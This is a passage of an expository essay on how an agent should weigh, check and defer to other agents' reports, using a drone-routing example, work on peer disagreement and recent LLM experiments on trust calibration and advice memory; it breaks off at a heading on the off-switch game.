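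One objection to equal weight is that a person's own careful thinking would count for almost nothing against 99 equals. Elga accepts this consequence if all 99 assessed the question independently. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, stresses how much this independence matters. If students believe something because their teacher does, their opinions add no evidence to the teacher's. The same is true of G and H when they copy a single source.

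### Judging the other side independently

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another gets $45. The two have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen argues that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

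The friend who got $43 may still find every step of their own calculation convincing. But they knew beforehand that they would find their own calculation convincing if the two disagreed, and they still expected to be wrong as often as the other person. Finding it convincing now is therefore no reason to change that expectation.

From this, Christensen draws a principle he later calls Independence. Under it, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own answer when you judge how much another person's answer should count. Otherwise A could argue that the corridor is clear, that B must therefore be wrong, and that A can ignore B's report. A could dismiss any number of better-informed agents in the same way.

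The principle still allows people to use facts about how they reached their answers. If the friend had said $450, more than the entire bill, Christensen would hardly change his mind. He has checked his answer against common sense, which is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has good reason to doubt that his friend did the same.

The question is harder when both people seem to have been equally careful. Christensen imagines working out the bill on paper, repeating it on a calculator, checking the result in several ways, and getting $43 each time. His friend appears to do the same but announces $45. Many people feel he should stay confident, but critics argue that he can do so only by relying on his own calculation.

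Christensen replies that careful checking changes the most likely explanation for the disagreement. Suppose each person has a 1 in 20 chance of making a slip in mental arithmetic, and the friend has a 1 in 10,000 chance of joking. If they disagree after calculating in their heads, a slip by either person is far more likely than a joke, so each is about equally likely to be wrong. If careful checking reduces the chance of a slip to one in a million, a joke becomes about 100 times as likely as a slip by Christensen. He knows he isn't joking, but he can't be as sure about his friend. He could have written this reasoning down before seeing the bill, because it doesn't use the figure of $43.

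A can use the same test by asking whether it could have given its reason for discounting B before analysing today's corridor. Suppose A's camera and radar agree in a third of cases, and that A is right 95% of the time when they agree and 65% of the time when they don't. Overall, A is still right 75% of the time. If the camera and radar agree today, A's odds are 19, three times B's, so the probability that the corridor is clear is 75%. If they don't agree, A's odds are only 1.86, and the corridor is blocked with a probability of 77%. (Both figures assume that B is equally reliable in the two kinds of case.)

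A can therefore discount B because A's camera and radar agree, if A has a record showing that its answers are more reliable when they do. A can't discount B just because A's own analysis looks convincing, unless convincing analyses have been right more often than others. If A finds every finished analysis convincing, then how convincing an analysis looks can't help A identify the good ones.

Independence also rules out scoring B's past reports by whether they agree with A's own analysis. Sometimes there is no neutral record. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and nearly every related moral question. If Ann sets aside all her views on these questions, she has no way to judge how reliable Beth is on them, so the equal weight view gives her no definite answer. A and B could get stuck in a similar way if they disagreed about what counts as a blocked corridor.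 They would need to agree on a definition before either could score the other's reports.

### Does it matter who reasoned well?

Kelly argues that the equal weight view ignores the evidence that the two people started with. Suppose two equals study the same evidence, which supports giving a claim a probability of 0.2. One gives it 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who judged the evidence correctly should move as far as the person who made a mistake.

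Kelly gives another example in which the evidence supports 0.3, but the two people arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference takes them both to 0.8. He doubts that two people can make a badly supported belief reasonable just by comparing their mistakes.

Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and what others concluded from it. Even someone who reasoned perfectly should usually move somewhat toward the others' conclusion. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof, shows it to several colleagues independently, and hears from each that it is wrong. The mathematician should become less confident, because even a correct reasoner can't be certain of having reasoned correctly. But in the $450 case, the size of the bill is such strong evidence that the friend's answer hardly counts.

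Kelly also thinks that Elga's argument about the 20 disputes doesn't apply to his total evidence view. The argument counts against always favouring your own answer by the same amount. On Kelly's view, how far you should favour your own answer depends on the evidence in each dispute, and sometimes you should favour the other person's.

Christensen agrees that the original evidence still matters, but he thinks supporters of equal weight can accept this. The person who started at 0.2 responded correctly to the evidence and then to a misleading disagreement, so moving to 0.5 can be reasonable. The person who started at 0.8 had a reason to move besides the disagreement, because the evidence never supported 0.8, so that person's 0.5 is still a mistake. Similarly, two people who settle on 0.8 may have responded properly to each other but not to the evidence.

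To test Kelly's view on the drones, suppose A and B analysed the same recordings. If the recordings clearly show an empty corridor and B misread them, Kelly's view allows A to give "clear" a higher probability than the 32% based on the two track records. If A misread them, it should give "clear" a lower probability than that. But A's analysis may look equally convincing to A in both cases. Across all 28 disagreements, A will be right nine times if it always trusts its own analysis and 19 times if it always follows B. It would be right all 28 times if it sided with whichever agent read the recordings correctly, but it would first have to know which agent that was.

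Kelly could answer that his view is about what is reasonable to believe and isn't meant as a procedure. He also holds that people who reason well are usually somewhat aware that they are doing so. If that is true of A, it should be able to detect some difference between its good analyses and its bad ones, and it can record how often it is right when it detects that difference. Christensen's principle allows A to use such a record. If A can't detect a difference, Kelly's view can explain afterwards who was justified, but it can't help A decide whether to launch.

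Kelly's emphasis on the evidence is more useful when A and B have different information. If A has camera footage and B has radar data, each may have drawn a sensible conclusion from its own data, and the combined data may support either answer. A should therefore combine the data if it can, and combine the verdicts only if B can't share its data or there is no time to analyse it.

The dispute remains open. *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes the later response to views like Elga's and Christensen's as largely negative. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, objects that the equal weight view undermines itself, because its supporters should become less confident in it given that many of their equals reject it. This is a serious problem for a general theory of rational belief, but it matters less to A, which can rely on verified outcomes instead of agreement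 among philosophers. Given the two reliabilities and independent errors, B is right in 19 of the 28 disagreements, whichever theory is correct.

### How people weigh advice

Elga thinks most people defer to advisers much less than the equal weight view requires, but this is an informal observation that he does not test with an experiment.

If he is right, people may give advice less weight than their own opinions because they know the reasons for their own opinions but often not the adviser's. Under Christensen's principle, this would not be a reason to favour oneself. Still, giving advice less weight is a mistake only if the adviser is at least about as reliable as the person they advise.

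Reacting more strongly to an adviser's failures than to its successes can also be justified. One more correct report would raise A's estimate of B from 0.864 to 0.870, while one more mistake would lower it to 0.826, a change about six times as large. B's record is good, so a mistake is more surprising than a success. For an agent that had been right in only two of 20 cases, a success should change the estimate more than another failure. Someone who still reacted more strongly to the failure would depart from the beta model, unless they had reason to think the agent was getting worse.

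## When is it worth consulting or checking the other agent?

With a 68% chance that the corridor is blocked, A will still be wrong in about one such case in three if it simply acts on the more probable answer. It could first send a scout drone to look. Suppose the scout costs 2 and always finds the truth, and that a wrong decision costs A 10 in either direction. A should send the scout when

cost of the check < probability of error × loss from the error

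| What A has | Chance that the likelier answer is wrong | Expected loss without a check | Worth paying 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B's report | 14% | 1.4 | No |
| B's report and its own analysis, which disagree | 32% | 3.2 | Yes |
| B's report and its own analysis, which agree | 5% | 0.5 | No |

If A has no analysis of its own, it should accept B's report unchecked. If A does its own analysis and disagrees with B, it should pay for a check. A's analysis is therefore useful for deciding when to check, even though A would side with B in every disagreement it didn't check. If A analyses each corridor and sends the scout only after a disagreement, its average loss, including the scout's fee, drops from 1.36 to 0.98. The analysis is worth doing if it costs less than about 0.39.

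The loss in this rule is how much worse the wrong act is than the right one. In the earlier example with the tight deadline, flying into a blocked corridor cost 50, a detour cost 40, and A's best choice was to launch. If launching turns out to be wrong, it costs A only 10 more than the detour would have. A perfect scout would therefore be worth 0.68 × 10 = 6.8 to A, even though A could lose a drone worth 50.

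### Checks that can be wrong

If the scout is right 90% of the time, A should go with whatever it reports. That lowers the expected loss after a disagreement from 3.2 to 1, and the saving of 2.2 just covers the scout's fee. A scout that is right 85% of the time saves only 1.7, which doesn't cover the fee. If the scout is right 60% of the time, A would still think the corridor was probably blocked after a report of "clear". The report can't change A's decision, so A would gain nothing from consulting the scout even if there were no fee.

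These figures assume that the scout's mistakes are independent of A's and B's. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models teams of language-model agents in which a checker may depend on the same faulty tool as the work it checks. A test that uses the tool takes fewer resources than an independent reviewer, but it is less robust and can fail just when the team needs it.

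For example, suppose A can rerun B's analysis at a cost of 0.5, and six of the nine errors B makes in 28 disagreements come from an outdated map. A rerun with the same map finds only the other three errors. If it never raises a false alarm, it saves 10 × 3/28, or about 1.1, for a net gain of about 0.6. The perfect scout is the better check here, because it saves 3.2 for a net gain of 1.2. With an up-to-date map, the rerun would find all nine errors and be better than the scout, with a net gain of 2.7. The paper's experiments test only whether its model is internally consistent, so they do not show how often real checkers share faults with the agents they check.

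### Checking as a way to learn

An agent that stops checking another agent's reports also stops learning how reliable that agent is. Suppose the first three reports from a newcomer, D, were all correct. D's estimated reliability is then 0.80, so A expects to lose 2 by following a report from D unchecked, the same amount it would lose by using the scout. After a fourth correct report, the estimate rises to 0.83 and the expected loss drops to 1.7. If A considers only today's decision, it should now stop checking.

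But there is still about a 33% chance that D's real reliability is below 80%. If it is 70%, A loses 3 per report on average without checking, compared with 2 if it checks. A may not discover this for a long time if it avoids every corridor D reports as blocked.

Suppose A can learn the outcome only by checking. One more check means a loss of 2, which is 0.33 more than the expected loss of 1.67 from following D. If D is right, the estimate rises to 0.86 and A can follow D with an expected loss of 1.43 per report. If D is wrong (probability 1/6), the estimate drops to 0.71 and A should check every later report, at a loss of 2 each. A's expected loss after the check averages 1.52 per later report, compared with 1.67 if A had learned nothing. The extra check is worthwhile if A expects at least three more reports from D.

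If A gets only one more report, it should skip the check. A long relationship justifies more checks at the start and occasional checks later in case D changes.

### Do language models buy the right checks?

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios with three decisions each. The instructions described how the partners behaved and what each action cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios. The other models did so in 57% to 82%.

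In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before the team possibly replaced one of them. Testing was worth its price in 42 scenarios and not in the other 32. Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests in those 32. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Almost all of these tests were of the partner that would stay, which is the more sensible one to test because the result stays relevant, but the price was still too high. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been useless even if free. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered the expected loss by only 0.046.

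Some models correctly bought more protection after a partner's failure than after a success, but they bought too much in both cases. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Testing only whether they became more cautious would not have revealed this mistake.

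The models did not have to guess the probabilities or prices, so their errors were mainly in working out what a check was worth. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, which corrected some errors and caused others. Each model attempted each scenario only once. Real agents would also have to estimate most of the figures themselves.

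### When advice makes a model worse

Checking shows whether an answer is right, while consulting only adds another opinion. If getting that opinion uses no extra resources, it can't lower the average accuracy of an agent that weighs each report by its odds of being right, because the agent can give a worthless report no weight. A language model may fail to do this and abandon its own correct answer after reading a fluent but wrong one.

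*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) presents a memory that helps a model decide which advisers to listen to and when to ignore them all. It has three parts: an estimate of each adviser's reliability, a way to adjust the model's attention, and a rule for when to decide without the advisers.

The memory estimates reliability with a Bayesian linear regression. Its inputs are the numbers that represent a question and an answer inside the central model as it reads them. The regression multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. Each adviser has its own weights for the question, so the memory can learn that an adviser is good at arithmetic but bad at physics without anyone sorting the questions by subject. All sources share the weights for the answer's content. The memory scores the central model's own answers in the same way, so it also estimates when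 that model is reliable.

After someone verifies an answer, the memory records +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, then moves the weights to reduce its prediction error. It moves them further when it has seen little similar evidence. To turn a score into a probability, it uses

reliability = Φ(expected score / √(1 + uncertainty))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. With no evidence, the expected score is 0 and the reliability is 0.5.

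In the simplest case, the model cannot distinguish between questions and the prior counts as much as one observation. Two correct answers then raise an adviser's estimated reliability to 0.72, and a wrong answer after that lowers it to 0.59. The beta model gives 0.75 and 0.60. The difference is larger for longer records: B's 18 correct reports in 20 give 0.77 instead of the beta model's 0.86. An adviser that was always wrong would never be estimated below about 0.16, and in the tests, advisers whose accuracy was almost zero still had estimates of around 0.2.

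The estimates then change how much attention the model pays to each adviser. When a language model produces text, it gives every earlier piece of text a weight. BaRe-Mem multiplies the weights on an adviser's answer by

(that adviser's reliability / the best adviser's reliability)^γ

where γ controls how strongly the differences count. With γ = 1, an adviser at 0.4 gets half the usual weight if the best adviser is at 0.8. But the best adviser always keeps its full weight, however bad it is, so this step can't protect a model whose advisers are all unreliable.

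### The rule for going alone

The decision to consult uses four quantities:

- T is the trust in the advice, the highest reliability estimate among the advisers on this question.
- κ (kappa) is the probability that the model is right on its own.
- ρ (rho) is the probability that it is right after consulting when trustworthy advice is available.
- δ (delta) is how far its accuracy drops below κ when it consults and the advice is unreliable.

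The expected accuracy with advice is T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ). Setting this equal to κ gives the level of trust above which consulting pays:

threshold = δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

With ρ = 0.80 and δ = 0.15, the threshold is 0.15/0.29, or 0.52, for a model that is right 66% of the time on its own (κ = 0.66), and 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, for one that is right 75% of the time. An adviser at 0.60 is therefore worth consulting for the first model but not for the second, because the second has less to gain and just as much to lose. The threshold reaches 1 at κ = 0.80, so a model with higher accuracy than that should never consult these advisers.

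If A were such a model, with κ = 0.75, B's reliability of 0.86 would exceed the threshold. The expected accuracy with B's advice would be 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.60, or about 77%. An agent that weighed the two answers by their odds would be right 86% of the time, so the model would lose most of the benefit of B's advice. When a mistake means a loss of 10, an improvement of two percentage points is worth only about 0.2, and A should not give up more than that for the advice.

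The threshold applies when ρ is higher than κ and δ is positive. If good advice helps and bad advice does no harm, the agent should always consult. If good advice makes the agent less accurate than it is alone and bad advice doesn't help either, it should never consult. In the remaining case, good advice hurts and bad advice helps, so under the formula the agent should consult only when trust is low. An agent that gets this result should probably doubt its estimates.

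BaRe-Mem learns ρ and δ from earlier questions on which the model consulted and someone verified the result. Applying the rule also requires the advisers' answers and the model's own, because the content of each answer affects the estimates. The rule therefore determines whether the model should use advice it already has, and the model still has to ask for that advice first.

### Tests with misleading advisers

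Feng and colleagues tested six central models, each with the same six advisers, on nine sets of questions. They replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the harder group, about 17,400 questions on science, general knowledge, reasoning and language:

| Share of misleading answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
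| Accuracy alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Always consults, no memory | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Always consults, with memory | 75.6% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 54.7% |
| Full BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| How often BaRe-Mem consults | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

Most of the benefit came from the memory when much of the advice was good, and from the option of going alone when nearly all the advice was bad. At the highest share of misleading answers, removing that option lowered the six central models' accuracy by 13 to 35 percentage points, while the full system stayed 1.5 to 2.8 points above the models' accuracy alone.

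In the easier group, which had mathematics, programming and reading questions, letting the model choose whether to consult made little difference. Qwen3-14B consulted on 85% of questions even when the share of misleading answers was highest, and the version that always consulted did as well or very slightly better. Wrong answers did little harm in this group even without the memory, so there was little to gain by avoiding them.

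The estimates are too low for good advisers and too high for bad ones, but this affects the choice only when it changes whether consulting or going alone has the higher estimated accuracy. The model also learns ρ and δ using the same distorted estimates, which can cancel part of the error. In the tests, consulting began to help at about the point BaRe-Mem predicted.

The system needs someone to verify answers, although about 170 verified questions were enough for a clear improvement. Like the basic beta model, it ignores the order of the evidence, so a long good record would make it slow to notice that an adviser had become worse. The experiments varied how misleading the advisers were between runs, which does not test a sudden change. BaRe-Mem also has to read and change the model's internal values, which an agent can't do if it only sends text to a commercial model.

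Such an agent could still use the threshold with simpler estimates of T and κ, but it should not rely on the model's stated confidence alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. A record of verified answers on similar questions is a safer basis for κ.

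Feng and colleagues also used the memory to choose workers for 6,404 small research tasks, and the results depended heavily on the quality of the checks. When the lead models judged the workers' reports themselves and could try another worker, five of the six completed 1.5 to 3 percentage points more of the larger tasks than without a check, and the sixth did slightly worse. Using the correct answers to check the reports instead added another 12 to 14 points. The memory received no information about workers the lead model did not ask, so a good worker that started with a low ranking had few chances to move up.

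### When several agents are worth having

Before learning which agent to ask, an operator can calculate how much accuracy could be gained by choosing among them. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) divides the accuracy from always choosing the best agent for each kind of question by the accuracy from choosing an agent at random. A ratio near 1 means the agents are about equally accurate on each kind of question, so choosing carefully gains little.

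The ratio can't show whether the agent should make a new choice for each question. In one of their examples, one of four agents is the best in all three subjects, with success rates of 65%, 85% and 88%. In another, three different agents have these success rates, each in the subject where it is best. The ratio is about 2.4 in both examples, because a perfect choice is right 79% of the time and a random one 33%. But in the first example, the operator could always use the best agent and dismiss the rest. Comparing a perfect choice with the best single agent distinguishes the two examples, since that ratio is 1 in the first and 2.4 in the second.

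Bhatt and colleagues account for cost by dividing an agent's expected accuracy by its price, which leaves out the cost of a mistake. In one subject, one agent is right 65% of the time at an average price of about 51, and another is right 3% of the time at an average price of about 2. Both have the same overall accuracy, so the method ranks the second higher. But the first has the lower expected total cost if a mistake costs more than about 79.

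They also ran a study in which people answered 60 multiple-choice mathematics questions and could hand any of them to an AI model or another person. Once they did, they had to accept that answer. Each of the four groups had 20 people:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help available | 59% |
| Free choice of when to use help | 58% |
| A program suggested whom to use | 61% |
| Same, but forced to use help after a mistake in the subject | 65% |

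The standard errors were between 3 and 4.4 percentage points, so even the largest difference could be due to chance. The last group also did better in every subject than either source of help, so good outsourcing can't fully explain its results. Its members must also have been right more often on the questions they answered themselves, perhaps because the rule made them more careful, as Bhatt and colleagues suggest.

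The study's scoring also gave people little reason to ask for help. A correct answer earned 10 points, but using the AI took away 3 and using the human helper took away 7. On the hardest questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time and the AI was right 51% of the time, so using it gained the average person only 0.7 points before the 3-point deduction. The human helper was no better than the average person. To earn the most points, the average participant should have answered every question alone.

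Another of their experiments shows why a population can't rely only on advice. In a simulated population, individuals can learn about a changing world directly, which carries a penalty, or copy others without one. Copied knowledge goes out of date, so copying may leave the population no better informed than if everyone had learned alone, a result known as Rogers' paradox. When a program chose how and from whom each of 1,000 individuals learned, the average level of adaptation rose from 0.58 to 0.93. But the program tracked each source's expected performance, which in practice someone would have to learn from verified outcomes.

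### How six models checked a partner

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much language models change their checking of a partner as they get to know it. In the experiment, four players must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, a player sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

Players start with four coins. In each round, a player can pass, pay a coin to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving player, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a random player dies. Each survivor's score is the number of coins they have left.

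Three players were copies of the model under test, and a script decided when the fourth answered correctly. Chen compared models that kept notes between games with the same models without notes. Since the models without notes could not learn from earlier games, the difference shows how much a partner's history reduced checking. The table gives the average number of checks per game by all players together:

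| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models checked about 60% to 85% less when they had memory than when they didn't. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. If the partner made a mistake in the first game, most models kept checking more than they did with a perfect partner, but Sonnet checked the same amount on average.

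When the partner was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus's average checking rose from 1.33 to 2.51 and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. These averages exclude the games in which the partner was wrong. The models checked less as the partner answered correctly again, but by the eleventh game most still checked more than they did with a perfect partner.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After the mistake in game 1, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the unreliable partner, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 3%. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks across the whole team. Checking a teammate that has made no mistakes takes as many resources as checking the one that has, and it is justified only if one player's failure is evidence about the others.

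GPT-5.1 had the highest score in all six conditions, from 3.80 coins per player with a perfect partner to 2.60 after three mistakes in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. The ranking of the other models changed between conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Sonnet with a perfect partner (3.79 to 3.08), but lower when the partner failed in the first two games (1.92 to 2.71).

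The game's rules favour quick decisions, so these scores do not show that agents should check as rarely in other settings. Suppose all four players are alive with four coins each, nobody else will volunteer, and one check would settle a player's only doubt. If the player checks, it has three coins left and a 75% chance of surviving the round, so it can expect 2.25 coins. If it volunteers at once and its password is wrong with probability e, it can expect 4 × (1 − e) coins. It should therefore check only if e is above about 44%. In a task without a deadline, the same player should check much more often.

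Chen ran five series of games for each model with a perfect partner, ten for each pattern of mistakes, and at least 50 separate games without memory. The puzzles used one- or two-digit numbers, and the scripted partner did not react to being checked. The differences between the models were found in these six versions and may not hold for later ones.

### Do clustered failures call for more suspicion?

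Chen argues that the models did more than Bayesian updating. Two failures close together made the Claude models more suspicious than two failures far apart, even though the failures far apart included a more recent one. Chen says a Bayesian that only counted failures would not react this way.

That argument can be tested by calculating how likely a failure would seem before each game. One calculation uses the beta model with a flat prior, which only counts. The other uses the two-state example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, in which an agent fails 5% of the time in its good state and 95% in its bad one. The predictions below are averages over the nine games in which the partner was right, to match Chen's figures:

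| Partner failed in games | Opus: share of checks aimed at partner | Sonnet: same share | Expected failure, counting | Expected failure, two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Simply counting past failures predicts more suspicion when the failures come in games 1 and 2 than in games 1 and 5, because the partner has two failures on its record for longer. It also correctly ranks the three patterns for Opus. The clustered failures in games 4 and 5 led to less targeting by Opus than the spread-out ones, so its results don't show a consistent effect of clustering. The two Claude models also made about as many checks in total after failures in games 1 and 2 as after failures in games 1 and 5, and the difference was mainly in whom they checked.

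If an agent's reliability can switch, there is good reason to react more strongly to adjacent failures than to spread-out ones. In the two-state model, the expected chance of another failure is 84% right after failures in games 1 and 2, but 63% right after failures in games 1 and 5 with three correct games between them. However, a few correct games bring that chance back down to about 15%, so the model's average expected chance of failure is higher when the failures are spread out, which is the opposite of what Chen found.

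A different Bayesian model can give averages in the opposite order. If the partner fails 5% of the time in one state and 50% in the other, and almost never changes state, the average is 0.41 when the failures are in games 1 and 2, and 0.38 when they are in games 1 and 5. Chen's results therefore count against some forms of Bayesian updating but don't rule it out in general. Sonnet's difference is much larger than any of these models predict, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because Sonnet's is a difference in the share of checks aimed at a partner, while the models' are differences in the probability of failure.

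A better test would compare failures in games 4 and 5 with failures in games 1 and 5, looking only at games 6 to 11. Both cases have the same number of failures and the same time since the last one, so counting predicts no difference between them. The two-state model predicts more suspicion after the adjacent failures. In game 6, it puts the chance of another failure at 82% after adjacent failures and 63% after separated ones, but the difference almost disappears by game 8.

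Even then, the players might not have the same evidence. Players are never told that the partner was wrong, so they have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death. After the partner has been right for three games, they check less and may miss a failure in game 5 that they would have noticed in game 2.

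## When should an agent hand over the decision, and what if the other party is its operator?

An agent that consults another can still reject the advice, but if A hands the launch decision to B, A accepts B's choice before knowing what it will be. It therefore matters how B chooses when one mistake is much worse than the other, and whether B wants what A wants.

### Total trust

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, describe deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. They call the condition for this total trust. A totally trusts B if, for every quantity and every number t,

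A's estimate, on learning that B's estimate is at least t, is also at least t

For example, if A learned only that B expects a delay of ten minutes or more, A would expect ten minutes or more too. A doesn't have to adopt B's exact figure. The condition also covers probabilities, because the estimated quantity can be 1 if the corridor is blocked and 0 if it is clear.

Dorst and colleagues prove that A totally trusts B exactly when A expects to do at least as well by letting B choose as by choosing for itself, whatever the options and payoffs. The theorem assumes that B pursues A's goals, so the two differ only in what they believe.

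*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two possible states, which here can be a clear and a blocked corridor. A considers them equally likely. If the corridor is clear, B gives "clear" a probability of 80%, and if it is blocked, B gives "blocked" 90%. A knows this about B but doesn't know which opinion B holds today. A bet pays 1 for naming the right state and loses 1 for naming the wrong one. B favours the true state in both cases, so A expects to gain 1 by letting B choose and 0 by choosing for itself.

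The theorem covers every other decision too. Suppose a launch gains 1 if the corridor is clear and loses L if it is blocked:

| Loss L | A alone | B | Expected gain, A alone | Expected gain, B decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Always launches | Always launches | (1 − L)/2 | (1 − L)/2 |
| 1/9 to 1 | Always launches | Launches only if clear | (1 − L)/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 to 4 | Never launches | Launches only if clear | 0 | 1/2 |
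| Above 4 | Never launches | Never launches | 0 | 0 |

B is too cautious when L is above 4, because it is only 80% confident in corridors that are certain to be clear. But A would not have launched either, so handing over never makes A worse off.

In the main example, A does not totally trust B, because A becomes only 68% confident that the corridor is blocked when B, which hasn't seen A's analysis, is 86% confident. So there must be some decision that A should keep, and the flight with the tight deadline is one. In 88 cases where A's analysis indicates "clear", B would take the detour 28 times, at a loss of 40 each, and lose three drones worth 50 each, for an average loss of 14.4 per case. If A launched every time, it would lose 22 drones, for an average loss of 12.5. But if a wrong decision in either direction means a loss of 10, A does better by handing over, with an average loss of 1.4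 instead of 2.5.

A could also send B its analysis first. B would then reach 68% too, and A could safely let B decide both kinds of case.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Under a simpler rule, known as Reflection, A would adopt whatever probability B holds. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule fails when an expert is unsure whether its own opinions are the right ones to follow. In the two-state example, B assigns 80% to "clear" only when the corridor is clear, so if A learns that B is at 80%, A should go to 100%.

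Under a popular repair, A adopts the opinion B would have after learning what its own opinion was. This rule is too weak. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert that assigns only 20% probability to the true state, whichever of two states is true. If the expert learned its own opinion, it could work out the truth, so it satisfies the rule. Yet anyone who let it bet for them would lose every time. Total trust rules this expert out, because if A learned that it gives "clear" at least 80%, A would conclude that the corridor is blocked.

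Most experts deserve trust on only some questions. An online essay, *local trust*, applies the condition to a single subject. Its example is a forecaster, Alice, who is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confident of rain. A client's confidence in rain rises from 40% to 75% on learning that Alice is at least 75% confident. It rises only to 70% if the client learns that she is exactly 75% confident, because she is slightly overconfident at that level.

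The client should still prefer Alice's choice to one based on the original 40%. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%, Alice will make a small mistake by taking it at 75%, but she will also take it when she is certain and right. The client would do better still to hear her forecast and then decide, so handing over is second best whenever an agent has the time and ability to combine the forecast with what it knows.

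### When the other party wants something else

Herrmann and colleagues extend the theorem to parties with different values. Suppose A loses 50 if it launches a drone into a blocked corridor and 10 if it takes a detour. It should launch when the probability that the corridor is blocked is below 20%. B's company cares a little less about A's delays and counts the detour as 8, so B launches only below 16%. Even if A accepts all of B's probabilities, the two will disagree about whether to launch whenever that probability is between 16% and 20%.

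If A hands over every possible decision, some will fall into that gap. But the difference in values will hardly ever matter if A hands over only the corridors on open ground, where B's probability is nearly always below 5% or above 90%.

Their theorem generalizes the first point. A can prefer B's choice in every decision only if B shares every strict preference between acts that A would have after learning exactly what B believes and values. Suppose they ranked one pair of acts differently. B could then face a decision between those two acts where the choice affects the result only if B has those beliefs and values. B would pick the act A considers worse, and the other cases couldn't make up for it because their results would be the same either way. The proof assumes that B is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the possible decisions are varied enough to include such a choice.

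Handing over only a narrow range of decisions requires much less agreement. In another of their examples, a forecaster says 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. A client who starts at 50% should let this forecaster decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, whatever the price. But if the price is 0.90 and the sale goes through only if the forecast is 60%, the client would want the ticket and the forecaster would refuse it. So the client can leave plain bets on rain to the forecaster, but not bets that also depend on the forecast.

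Better information can also fail to make up for different values. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so opening it gains her 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two wrong values. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability, and this lowers her average to 1.92. She should decide for herself. (The score that Herrmann and colleagues give for Bob doesn't match their own list of cases, but the verdict is the same.)

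An agent may also face different problems from its principal, a property they call reach. In their last example, Alice and Bob think alike and want the same thing, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five. Alice gains 0.67 per box on average, while Bob gains 1.90 because his two extra boxes are good. Alice could pay him a fee of 1.20 per box and still gain more than she would by choosing herself. Similarly, B might be worth its fee to A because B's licence covers a higher flight lane. But if the extra options are dangerous, handing over the decision can be a mistake even when B reasons perfectly and shares A's values.

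These results assume that both parties consistently maximise expected value, which language models often don't do. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error which decisions to hand over, but they consider this less suitable as the stakes rise.

### The off-switch game

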